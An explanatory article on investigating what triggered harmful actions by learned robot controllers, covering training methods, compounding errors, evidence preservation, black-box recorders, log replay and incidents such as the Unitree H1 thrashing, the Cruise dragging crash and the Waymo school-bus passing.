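# Finding what triggered a harmful action by a learned robot controller

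## What an investigation has to explain

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction, into robot motion. The robot's permitted limits are the places, speeds, forces and tasks that its owners authorise. When the robot leaves those limits and does harm, engineers work backward from the recordings to find the trigger, and they often suspect something that was absent from the network's training. That suspicion is hard to prove because the robot's behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights adjusted during training, so no line of code contains the rule it followed.

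As is typical in such cases, the public learned little about why a humanoid robot thrashed on a crane in 2025. On 19 July Cix Liv, of the San Francisco robot-combat company REK, posted a video of the robot hanging in a harness and flailing its arms and legs until the crane came down. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reported that the crash narrowly missed the technicians and identified the robot as an H1, a model about 1.8 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. Liv blamed human error, writing that his team "ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy is a controller that drives arms and legs together.

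This is the operator's own account. As Ngo noted, nobody had independently verified the clip, and some viewers thought it was a publicity stunt. Futurism also left that possibility open, and thought the robot was a G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in an incident database, identifies the robot as an H1, but its text was generated by an AI system and adds no new observations. Still, Liv's explanation is specific, and what engineers know about training makes it worth taking seriously.

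### How engineers train a controller

Most learned controllers come from one of two methods. In imitation learning a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot, and the recording pairs each set of sensor readings with the action that the person chose. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the result as a deep network that maps sensor observations to control targets. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average squared gap between the network's output $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ and the demonstrated action $a_i$ over $N$ recorded pairs:

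$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning trains a network using a score instead of demonstrations. The network acts, usually in simulation, a formula rewards or penalises each step, and training shifts the weights toward actions that earned more. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid this way in *HAFO*, using one network for the upper body and one for the lower. Each network is trained to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The researchers randomly varied the simulated conditions and pushed the simulated robot so that training covered many disturbances before the networks ran on hardware.

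Both methods score the network only on inputs that occurred during training, so two networks can score identically on all of those inputs and still give opposite outputs on one that never occurred. What a network does on such an input depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how it extends the patterns it fitted. Training coverage is the range of situations, and combinations of situations, that the training data represent. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it is rare in or absent from those data by a stated measure.

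Neural networks often behave sensibly in situations outside their training data. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024), a human operator overrode an H1 robot's arms and waved them about while the robot ran a policy for jumping and climbing. The robot kept its balance, even though the paper describes the situation as out-of-distribution for the policy. Evidence that a situation was new is therefore not enough to show that the novelty contributed to a harmful action.

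### How small errors grow

A network that labels photographs makes each mistake in isolation, since its label for one picture does not alter the next picture. A robot's action changes what its sensors record a moment later. Suppose a controller adds a small error $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the robot and controller together multiply any existing deviation by a factor $L$ before the next step. The deviation then follows $e_{t+1}=Le_t+\varepsilon$, and starting from zero it reaches, after $T$ steps,

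$$e_T=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\neq 1).$$

If a robot makes an error of 1 millimetre per step for 50 steps, its deviation never exceeds 10 millimetres when $L=0.9$. When $L=1$, the errors add up to 50 millimetres, and when $L=1.1$, the robot ends more than a metre off.

Real robots do not have a single $L$, but the toy model captures a problem that researchers have known about for decades. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's work of 1988, at the start of imitation learning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, an imitating network's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable and the demonstrator's behaviour is simple. When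 actions are discrete choices, the growth is at most polynomial. In terms of the toy model, the demonstrator's $L$ can be below 1 while the imitator's is above 1, because the demonstrator never strayed and so never showed how to recover. According to the same paper, demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path remove the problem. Action chunking, in which the network sets a short run of actions at a time, also reduced the error in its experiments.

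The cause of a violent movement may be small and may occur well before the movement. Once a robot is swinging wildly, its sensors produce readings unlike those it was trained on, whatever started the swing. An investigator who looks only at the moment of impact will therefore find many unfamiliar inputs, but the controller's own earlier actions may have produced them.

### Trigger and root cause

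The trigger is the feature of the situation, or combination of features, without which the harmful action would not have occurred. The root cause is the condition in design, data, testing or management that let the trigger lead to harm.

If Liv's account is right, the trigger was the loss of ground contact while a full-body policy was running. The root cause has to be something else. Candidates include training that never included a hanging robot, software that would start the policy without checking for ground contact, and a crew with no start-up checklist. Using a crane that the robot could pull over is another candidate, since it turned flailing into a crash. "Human error" identifies neither the trigger nor the root cause, because it describes what a person did without explaining why the robot allowed it.

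Taken literally, the definition of a trigger is too broad, since it includes the charged battery, without which the robot would not have thrashed. The useful candidates are features that distinguish the incident from the uneventful runs before it. The H1's normal start-up procedure helps identify them. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 · Humanoid*, a distributor's guide, recommends hanging the robot from a frame, powering it on, lowering the frame until the feet touch the ground, and only then engaging the mode in which it stands and walks. Hanging the robot is therefore routine, as is running a balancing controller, but if Liv is right, doing both at once caused the thrashing.

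### Four claims to establish

To say that an unfamiliar feature triggered a harmful action is to make four separate claims:

1. The feature reached the controller's inputs.
2. It was rare or absent in training.
3. The controller's output depended on it.
4. Without it the robot would have stayed within its permitted limits.

The claim that an unfamiliar object triggered a harmful action can be wrong in several ways. An object outside the camera's view cannot affect the network through the camera. The trigger can be a feature that was common in training, perhaps because the demonstrations taught the wrong response to it, in which case novelty does not explain the harm. An unfamiliar object can also be in plain view without changing the output. Finally, a feature can change the output without causing the harm. For example, a reflection might shift a gripper by two centimetres during a movement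 that would have hit somebody anyway.

These claims also need different evidence. The first needs recordings of the network's inputs, and the second needs a measure of unfamiliarity. For the fourth, the best evidence is a removal test, which reruns the incident with one feature removed and everything else held fixed.

### How the H1 account fares

The press accounts of the H1 incident include a video but no sensor recordings, so the first claim rests on inference from similar machines. Lost ground contact can affect a network's inputs even if no sensor measures it directly. Dong and colleagues list the inputs to their humanoid's policy as the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity, the positions and speeds of 29 joints, the previous action and the current commands, with no foot-contact sensor. Hanging would change these inputs indirectly, because the legs would meet no resistance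 and the torso would sway. Some systems also estimate the height of the robot's body, and *HumanoidNDM* (2026) reports that its estimate becomes unreliable during a jump because the feet no longer have valid contact with the ground. A controller that used such an estimate would receive a bad value. REK's robot probably had some indirect signal of this kind, but Liv did not identify the policy in the post.

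Circumstantial evidence supports the second claim. Dong and colleagues say that operators usually put the robot's feet on the ground, adjust its posture, start the policy and then release the rope. They describe their own controller, published four months after the video, as the first locomotion controller that can start and run stably while the robot is hanging. If they are right, policies in mid-2025 did not generally work on a suspended robot, and the obvious reason is that they had not been trained for it.

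The wording of the feature matters, though. In the simulated training that *Embrace Collisions* (2025) describes, each run typically begins with the robot about 6 centimetres above the ground, a drop of roughly a tenth of a second. Such a controller could have its feet off the ground at the start of every run, but these drops would not expose it to hanging from a rope for many seconds. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) attributes robot mishaps partly to training in labs and simulation. That is fair as a generalization, but it doesn't help establish what REK's policy had trained on.

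The third claim has experimental evidence, but from other controllers. Dong and colleagues simulated a robot on a rope with their full controller and with a version trained without force adaptation, in which a virtual spring and damper imitate the pull of a rope. The full controller scored 0.38 for smoothness of actions, where lower is smoother, and the reduced one scored 4.52. The average error in following arm and upper-body motions rose from 0.20 to 1.16 radians. They also report that a comparison controller went into violent oscillation on the rope, which they attribute to emergency corrections in response to normal swinging. That matches the video well. However, this explanation is their interpretation of the motion, and the simulated comparison varied the training while keeping the robot on the rope. The evidence makes Liv's mechanism credible but does not show that it operated in his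 robot.

Other mechanisms can produce similar-looking behavior. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) gives a different account of the same event, in which the robot "lost his stability sensors". Such a failure could make a robot thrash with its feet planted on the floor. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1's built-in motion controller keeps issuing zero-speed commands, and that starting custom software before the robot enters development mode can make it jitter.

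In a separate incident reported in May 2025, an H1 flailed on a crane in a Chinese factory. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, relayed preliminary reports of a coding error, while New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* considered a faulty program and a tether that upset the robot's sense of balance as possible causes. Unitree had confirmed neither when New Atlas published. In August 2026, a humanoid at a Beijing conference fell on its back and thrashed after its remote connection reportedly failed, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference, Operators Struggle to Stop*. A robot on its back also has its feet off the ground, so the lost connection and the lack of ground contact might both have contributed.

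Almost no evidence supports the fourth claim. The press accounts describe no rerun of the same policy with the robot standing on the floor. Futurism reported that Liv later said the robot still walks, which is weak evidence against lasting damage to its sensors or motors, but he did not say which controller it was using. His explanation is plausible and probably the best available, but the support for it comes almost entirely from other robots.

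### The warehouse example

In an invented example, a learned controller operates a mobile robot with an arm in a warehouse. Engineers trained the controller on 12,000 demonstrations. Two days after a software update, in low sunlight, the robot leaves its permitted zone and strikes a worker carrying a foil sheet.

The possible triggers are the foil sheet, the low sun and the update. The foil and the sun would both affect the controller through its cameras, and investigators can check whether the 12,000 demonstrations contain anything like each of them. They also have to check for the combination, because low sun on foil can cause camera glare that neither would produce alone, and the demonstrations may include shiny objects and evening light but never both at once.

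The update differs from the other possible triggers because no camera records it. It might have replaced the network's weights, in which case the investigators need the new network's training data. It might have changed how the software brightens or crops images before the network receives them, which could make an ordinary scene unfamiliar to the network. Or it might have altered only the software that keeps the robot inside its zone. The controller could then have produced the same motion before the update, with the zone software stopping it each time, and the update would be part of the root cause rather than the trigger. If the robot worked for two days after the update without trouble, the update alone was not enough to cause the harmful action, despite its suspicious timing.

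## Securing the records and reconstructing the event

Investigators can compare the old software with the new to see what the update to the warehouse robot changed, if somebody kept the old version. Many robots overwrite their oldest data once storage fills up, so putting a robot back to work after an accident can erase the recordings of it. Investigators should isolate the robot, block further updates and copy its storage before anyone restarts the robot.

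### What to preserve

| Record | What investigators can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the foil sheet or the glare reached the cameras |
| Processed inputs, exactly as the network received them | Whether cropping, resizing or brightness correction altered or removed the foil or glare |
| Network outputs | What motion the controller requested |
| Motor commands and measured joint positions | Whether other software changed the request, and whether the motors carried it out |
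| Model version, with its weights, settings and image-processing code | Which network to rerun, and which training data to examine |
| Random seed | Whether chance played a part in the output |
| Clock offsets | In what order things happened |
| Operator messages | Whether a person or another computer ordered the movement |
| Safety-stop events | Whether a protective system reacted, and when |

A robot's software usually crops and shrinks each picture before the network receives it, so raw and processed images differ even if they look alike. If the foil sheet was in the area cropped out, it appears in the raw recording but never reached the network through that camera. Conversely, a software update that swaps the red and blue channels leaves the raw video looking normal, but the network receives pictures unlike any in its training data.

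The network's outputs and the motor commands can differ for a similar reason. If the zone software corrected the controller's motion near the boundary until the update, those corrections will appear only as differences between the two records. An investigator who has only the motor commands could conclude that the controller never commanded a move out of the zone before the update.

The random seed matters because some controllers begin each decision with random numbers and refine them into a movement. The seed fixes the whole sequence of numbers, but the ones used at the moment of the accident depend on how many the controller had drawn since start-up. Logging the generator's current state, or the random numbers themselves, is safer than logging only the seed.

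### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, storing sensor readings and relevant internal states. Their group built and tested versions for the e-puck and MIRO robots, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for robots that interact with people. They chose the word "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such robots without a recorder.

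The draft specifies one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that indexes the stored data, and a long series of operational records. An operational record can hold requested and actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, text commands, battery level, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason attached. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record carries a checksum, a short number computed from its contents, which exposes accidental corruption.

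The draft has serious gaps for a learned controller. Every field in an operational record is optional except labels, sizes, times and checksums, so a record can omit motor positions and camera frames. The robot's version number is also optional. The draft has no dedicated field for the network's weights or random seed, though manufacturers could put them in custom fields.

The suggested timing is also too slow for a fast accident. The draft defaults to one motor and sensor record every 2 seconds and one camera frame every 10. If the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, it covers 3 metres between motor records and 15 metres between pictures. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest operational record. A recorder with room for 400 records, written every 2 seconds, would hold about the last 13 minutes. The draft is a first version for social robots, and a manufacturer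 can record faster, but an investigator should not assume that a robot with a black box has a usable record.

The decision field poses a deeper problem because a learned controller outputs joint movements with no reason attached. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot logs "obstacle detected" as the reason for a turn, which a programmer can make it do if its code contains a rule about obstacles. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is plausible for a module that reasons by explicit rules, but with a complete copy of a neural network's internal numbers, an investigator could reproduce the decision but not explain it.

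### Testing the recorder on a mock accident

In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out an accident with a powered exoskeleton, which straps to the wearer's arms to help with lifting. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the scenario. A warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work unsupervised, a box hits him in the face, and colleagues find him unconscious. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only the type of robot involved, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log. The recorder had stored twelve values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint.

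In the case of the falling box, the investigators confidently concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power, because every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident. They were right, since the organisers had cut the power as part of the plan, though the log did not show why the power was lost. But the debriefing revealed that a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The paper therefore recommends a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Testimony helped to resolve the ambiguity, as Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the device was stiff.

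The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The exoskeleton's log contained no arm movements at the time of the scuffle, which was some evidence that he had not. But they had little confidence in this evidence because a fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data that day. Even a complete log might have left some doubt, because a man can shove somebody with his shoulder without bending his elbows.

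The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues similarly argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should weigh a robot's explanation of its own behaviour alongside witnesses and experts instead of treating it as neutral. A reasonable compromise is to take witnesses' first accounts before showing them any data, and interview them again once the timeline is ready.

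### Putting the records on one timeline

A robot's cameras, control computer and safety system may each have a separate clock. The 2022 draft standard stores both the robot's time and the recorder's time for this reason. Clocks also run at slightly different speeds, so investigators need to correct for drift as well as for a fixed offset. If $t_{\text{dev}}$ is the time on a device and $t_{\text{ref}}$ the time on the clock chosen as the reference, a simple correction is

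$$t_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\,t_{\text{dev}}+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the relative speed of the clocks and $\beta$ the offset. Two events that appear in both records are enough to find both numbers.

Suppose the warehouse robot's safety system logs two test stops at 100.00 and 3,700.00 seconds, and the control computer logs the same stops at 102.40 and 3,702.76. Then $\alpha=1.0001$ and $\beta=2.39$, so a safety stop logged at 2,000.00 seconds happened at 2,002.59 on the control computer's clock. Adding only the 2.40-second offset from the first test would place the stop 0.19 seconds too early. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels almost 30 centimetres in that time, so the error could change the finding on whether it was inside its zone when the stop came.

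More than two shared events are better, because the extra ones test the correction. Collisions are useful because they produce a jolt in the accelerometer data, a spike in motor current and a visible movement in the video. Investigators should also distinguish when a sensor took a reading from when the computer stored it. A camera frame that took 150 milliseconds to reach the controller could not have influenced a command issued 100 milliseconds after the shutter opened.

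### Open-loop replay

Once the records are on one timeline, investigators can check them by feeding the recorded inputs to a copy of the network and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. This is open-loop replay. If $o_t$ is the processed input at step $t$, $a_t$ the logged output and $\pi_\theta$ the controller with its preserved weights, the gap is

$$d_t=\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t)-a_t\rVert .$$

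The gap may not be exactly zero even when everything is in order, because different processors round numbers differently. Replaying an uneventful hour from the same robot gives a baseline for the size of a harmless gap.

Some controllers' outputs also depend on earlier inputs or actions. The humanoid policy that Dong and colleagues trained receives its previous action as an input, so a replay should supply the logged action at each step rather than the recomputed one, which could let small rounding differences accumulate. If a controller retains a memory of earlier inputs, the replay needs to restore that memory or start early enough to rebuild it. A controller that uses action chunking computes several actions at once, so the output to compare may come from a calculation made several steps earlier.

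A mismatch means that something in the reconstruction differs from what ran on the robot, and its pattern can help to locate the difference:

- A gap at every step, including the uneventful ones, suggests the wrong weights or the wrong image processing.
- A gap that grows and shrinks with the robot's speed suggests misaligned times. If shifting the inputs by one frame closes it, the timeline needs correcting.
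- A gap that opens suddenly suggests an input that nobody recorded, such as a new instruction, or a switch to another controller.
- If the network's outputs match but the motor commands differ, other software changed the motion after the network had produced it.

Further experiments on the network are of little use until investigators have explained the mismatch, because they may be studying the wrong network or the wrong inputs.

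If the controller draws random numbers and nobody saved them, investigators cannot replay the event exactly. They can instead run the network a thousand times on the same input and check whether any run produces the logged action. If only three runs produce a swing toward the worker, the records are consistent with the logged action, but the controller would usually have acted differently in the same scene.

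A match shows that the preserved network, given the preserved inputs, produces the logged output. In the warehouse case, investigators could also run the same raw images through the software from before the update. If the old version outputs the same swing, the update did not create the controller's response to that scene, and investigators would then suspect the zone software. Finding out where the robot would have gone after a different action takes a closed-loop rerun, because in a replay the recorded inputs stay the same whatever the network outputs.

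### The Cruise crash, second by second

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) filed two linked reports with a state regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the car's behaviour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines. Only part of the car's software was learned, and redactions hide much of its design. A deep-learning model predicted how other road users would move, while a collision protocol chose the car's response to an impact.

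The car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. Times are in seconds from the moment the car first touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against the signal. The car, at about 5.5 mph, has been tracking her for half a minute. It predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
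| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. The paths that the car predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but its planning software does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane. The car, at about 18.4 mph, is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
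| −0.25 | The car detects occupied space ahead and begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop. |
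| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

Merging records also exposes mistakes in the reports themselves. Exponent's summary puts the Nissan's brake lights 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck the pedestrian. The detailed account puts them 1.7 seconds later than the summary does, 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan. Koopman found that the reports are inconsistent about when the Nissan stopped, with possible times from 0.2 seconds before the car's impact to 0.4 seconds after it.

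Whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian is less clear than Exponent suggests in its summary. Exponent says there that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, because that deadline fell about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. The redacted pages may explain the discrepancy. Koopman concludes that physics did not rule out stopping in time, but the deadline was also the moment she landed in the car's lane, so this is true only if the car reacted instantly or had begun to react earlier.

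The evidence about the dragging is stronger. The collision software used the object's tracked position just before contact to decide where an impact occurred. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the car's side. The protocol would have triggered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it directed the car to move to the outermost lane before stopping.

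The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car therefore drove on after pausing for about a twentieth of a second. Exponent found that the car's failure to recognise the pedestrian as a person did not contribute to this movement, because the protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

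The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera's video throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The distinction between raw and processed records matters here because the part of the software that chose the manoeuvre did not have the information in the video in a usable form.

Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the logged perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame to see what the software computed on the night of the incident. The unredacted parts of the report do not describe rerunning the software on the recorded inputs, so the public record offers no independent check that those inputs reproduce the logged decisions.

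### What Cruise told the regulators

Minutes after the crash, Cruise's staff had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood. Remote operators had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them described audible bumps, according to interview notes. Cruise did not interview those operators until more than a week later.

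Quinn Emanuel converted the timestamps on internal messages from Universal Time to San Francisco time, seven hours behind, to establish who knew what. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, drawing on the remote operators' data, told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators, but the communications team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

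The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had asked by email how the car moved after the impact and whether its systems could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. According to notes from Cruise's preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the dragging the biggest issue. At the briefing, the director tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings that day from seeing the video clearly and in full. City agencies watched it without trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise's staff.

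Koopman documents that Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written reports it had to send NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise first included the dragging in its 30-day report, on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

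Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and a belief that the video needed no explanation. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors, but no regulators. It could not determine which video Cruise had shown the California department. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also notes that they describe no methodical effort to preserve the car's configuration or communication logs beyond downloading its data. Investigators should keep a copy of whatever they show an outside body, and record when they showed it and who was present, because what they showed may later be disputed.

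### Which recording duties apply

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but this duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

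Most industrial robots fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Omnibus exempts products under that regulation from direct application of the AI Act. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, but it has no fixed date for doing so. Any further logging duties for these robots depend on those requirements.

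The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires certain autonomous machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must make it possible to retain those data for a year. It also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For a new warehouse robot, these rules would probably cover the software that enforces its zone. They do not clearly require anyone to keep the camera images that the motion controller received, which are needed to replay the accident.

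UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, covers cars that keep their lane automatically and hand control back to a driver on request. Their data storage system must record when automation switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether a person or the software was driving, but they contain too little data to rerun a network. The United States does not apply the regulation, so Cruise was not bound by it. Cruise's far more detailed recordings came from its own system.

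## Ruling out faults, commands and human decisions

Investigators who search an accident's recordings for something unfamiliar will usually find it, because uneventful recordings contain unfamiliar things too. Suppose that 60 of every 100 uneventful minutes in the warehouse include at least one object missing from the 12,000 demonstrations. Finding such an object in the minute of the accident raises the odds that an unfamiliar object was the trigger by a factor of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A failing camera or a mistaken instruction can produce the same swing of the arm, and engineers can usually test for those more quickly.

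### Other causes and their tests

| Cause | How it can look like a reaction to something unfamiliar | Test that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | The network receives a false picture and produces a normal response to it | Point the suspect sensor at an ordinary scene, and a sound one at a reconstruction of the incident |
| Delay | The network's output suits a scene that has already changed | Rerun the incident without the delay, and an ordinary scene with it |
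| Worn actuator | The arm misses the position that the network requested | Send the logged motor commands to the same arm in an empty room, then to a sound arm |
| Wrong command | The robot correctly carries out an instruction that it should not have received | Rerun the incident with the usual instruction |
| Remote operator | A person steers the robot or gives it false information | Look for an operator's input just before the action, then rerun the event with that input removed or corrected |
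| Tampering | Somebody has altered the weights, the software or the messages | Compare the robot's files with a trusted copy, and run the recorded inputs through that copy |
| New software | The same scene now produces a different action | Run the old and new versions in the same reconstructed scene |

An open-loop replay helps with only some of these. If the preserved network reproduces the logged output and the joints followed it, a worn actuator is unlikely. But a replay feeds the network the same images it received on the day, including any that were wrong or late, so the outputs can match perfectly even if the camera was broken.

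Low sun on foil can wash out part of an image, and so can a failing camera. To tell them apart, investigators can put a working camera of the same model in the same place, with the sun at the same angle and a similar sheet in view. If that image washes out too, the scene is enough to explain the washed-out area. If the original camera produces white patches even when it faces a plain wall, it is faulty. A faulty camera can give the network an input unlike anything in its training even though nothing in the warehouse was new, and retraining the network on foil sheets would not repair the camera.

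Images that arrive late still look normal. If a worker walks toward the robot at 1.4 metres per second while the robot drives toward the worker at 1.5, the gap closes at 2.9 metres per second. An image that arrives 0.3 seconds late then shows the worker almost 90 centimetres farther away than they are.

Joint records can also be misleading. Some arms measure position at the motor, before the gearbox, so play in a worn gearbox can shift the gripper without appearing in the log. Video from an external camera may show the shift.

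Ruling out tampering requires stronger evidence than the checksums in the draft black-box standard, because an intruder who changes a file can compute a new checksum for it. Investigators need a cryptographic fingerprint of the original files, stored where the intruder could not reach it. Even if the robot's files match it, somebody may have altered the training data, in which case the manufacturer's own copy of the network would have the same bad weights.

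### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

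The message log suggests that the assistant's answer prompted the car to move. The car stayed where it was while four drivers ignored a stopped school bus and passed it, and it moved only after the assistant answered. A search for an unfamiliar stimulus would have led to the drivers instead, because such behaviour may be rare in training data and the software might have treated it as a sign that the road was open. The camera images alone could not refute this more complicated explanation.

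One test is to rerun the event with the answer changed to "Yes". If the car waits, the wrong answer was a trigger. The NTSB describes no such rerun and has not determined the probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). One wrong answer also would not explain the other passings in the Austin series, which began before Waymo's software recall of December 2025.

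Unfamiliarity may still have contributed to the car sending the assistant a question. The signals were operating in clear daylight, but something about the bus or the traffic may have made the car's software uncertain. The preliminary account does not explain why the question was sent, what the assistant could see, how the software weighs an assistant's answer, or which parts of the software are learned. Those details matter for the root cause, because a system that lets one wrong answer release a stopped car has a weakness regardless of who gives the answer.

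### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Ürümqi, China, spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, and nobody has established the exact cause.

A person may have been controlling the robot. 林's Hong Kong news report, *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, cites an account in the newspaper Dahe Daily in which the boy's parent said the person in charge of the park was operating it. This is much weaker than the record from Austin, where investigators have the wording of the question and the answer. Dahe Daily phoned the park for an explanation and the park hung up, according to 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026). Unitree had not commented publicly on the cause when Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public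 demo in China* was published.

The reports even disagree about what the robot did next. 星島頭條 says it stopped the show at once and backed away, which could mean that somebody pressed a stop button. According to Mint, it stumbled backwards, regained its balance and carried on with the routine.

"Operating" could mean either steering the robot step by step or pressing one button that starts a long routine. In the second case, the operator chose when and where to hold the show, and the controller produced the kick. The boy may not have affected the motion. The humanoid policy that Dong and colleagues trained receives no camera images, and a controller with similar inputs could not detect a child before touching him. Investigators could compare the time of the last button press with the start of the spin, then run the same routine in an empty hall. If the robot makes the same kick there, an unfamiliar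 child in view does not explain the movement, though the lack of a barrier would help to explain the injury.

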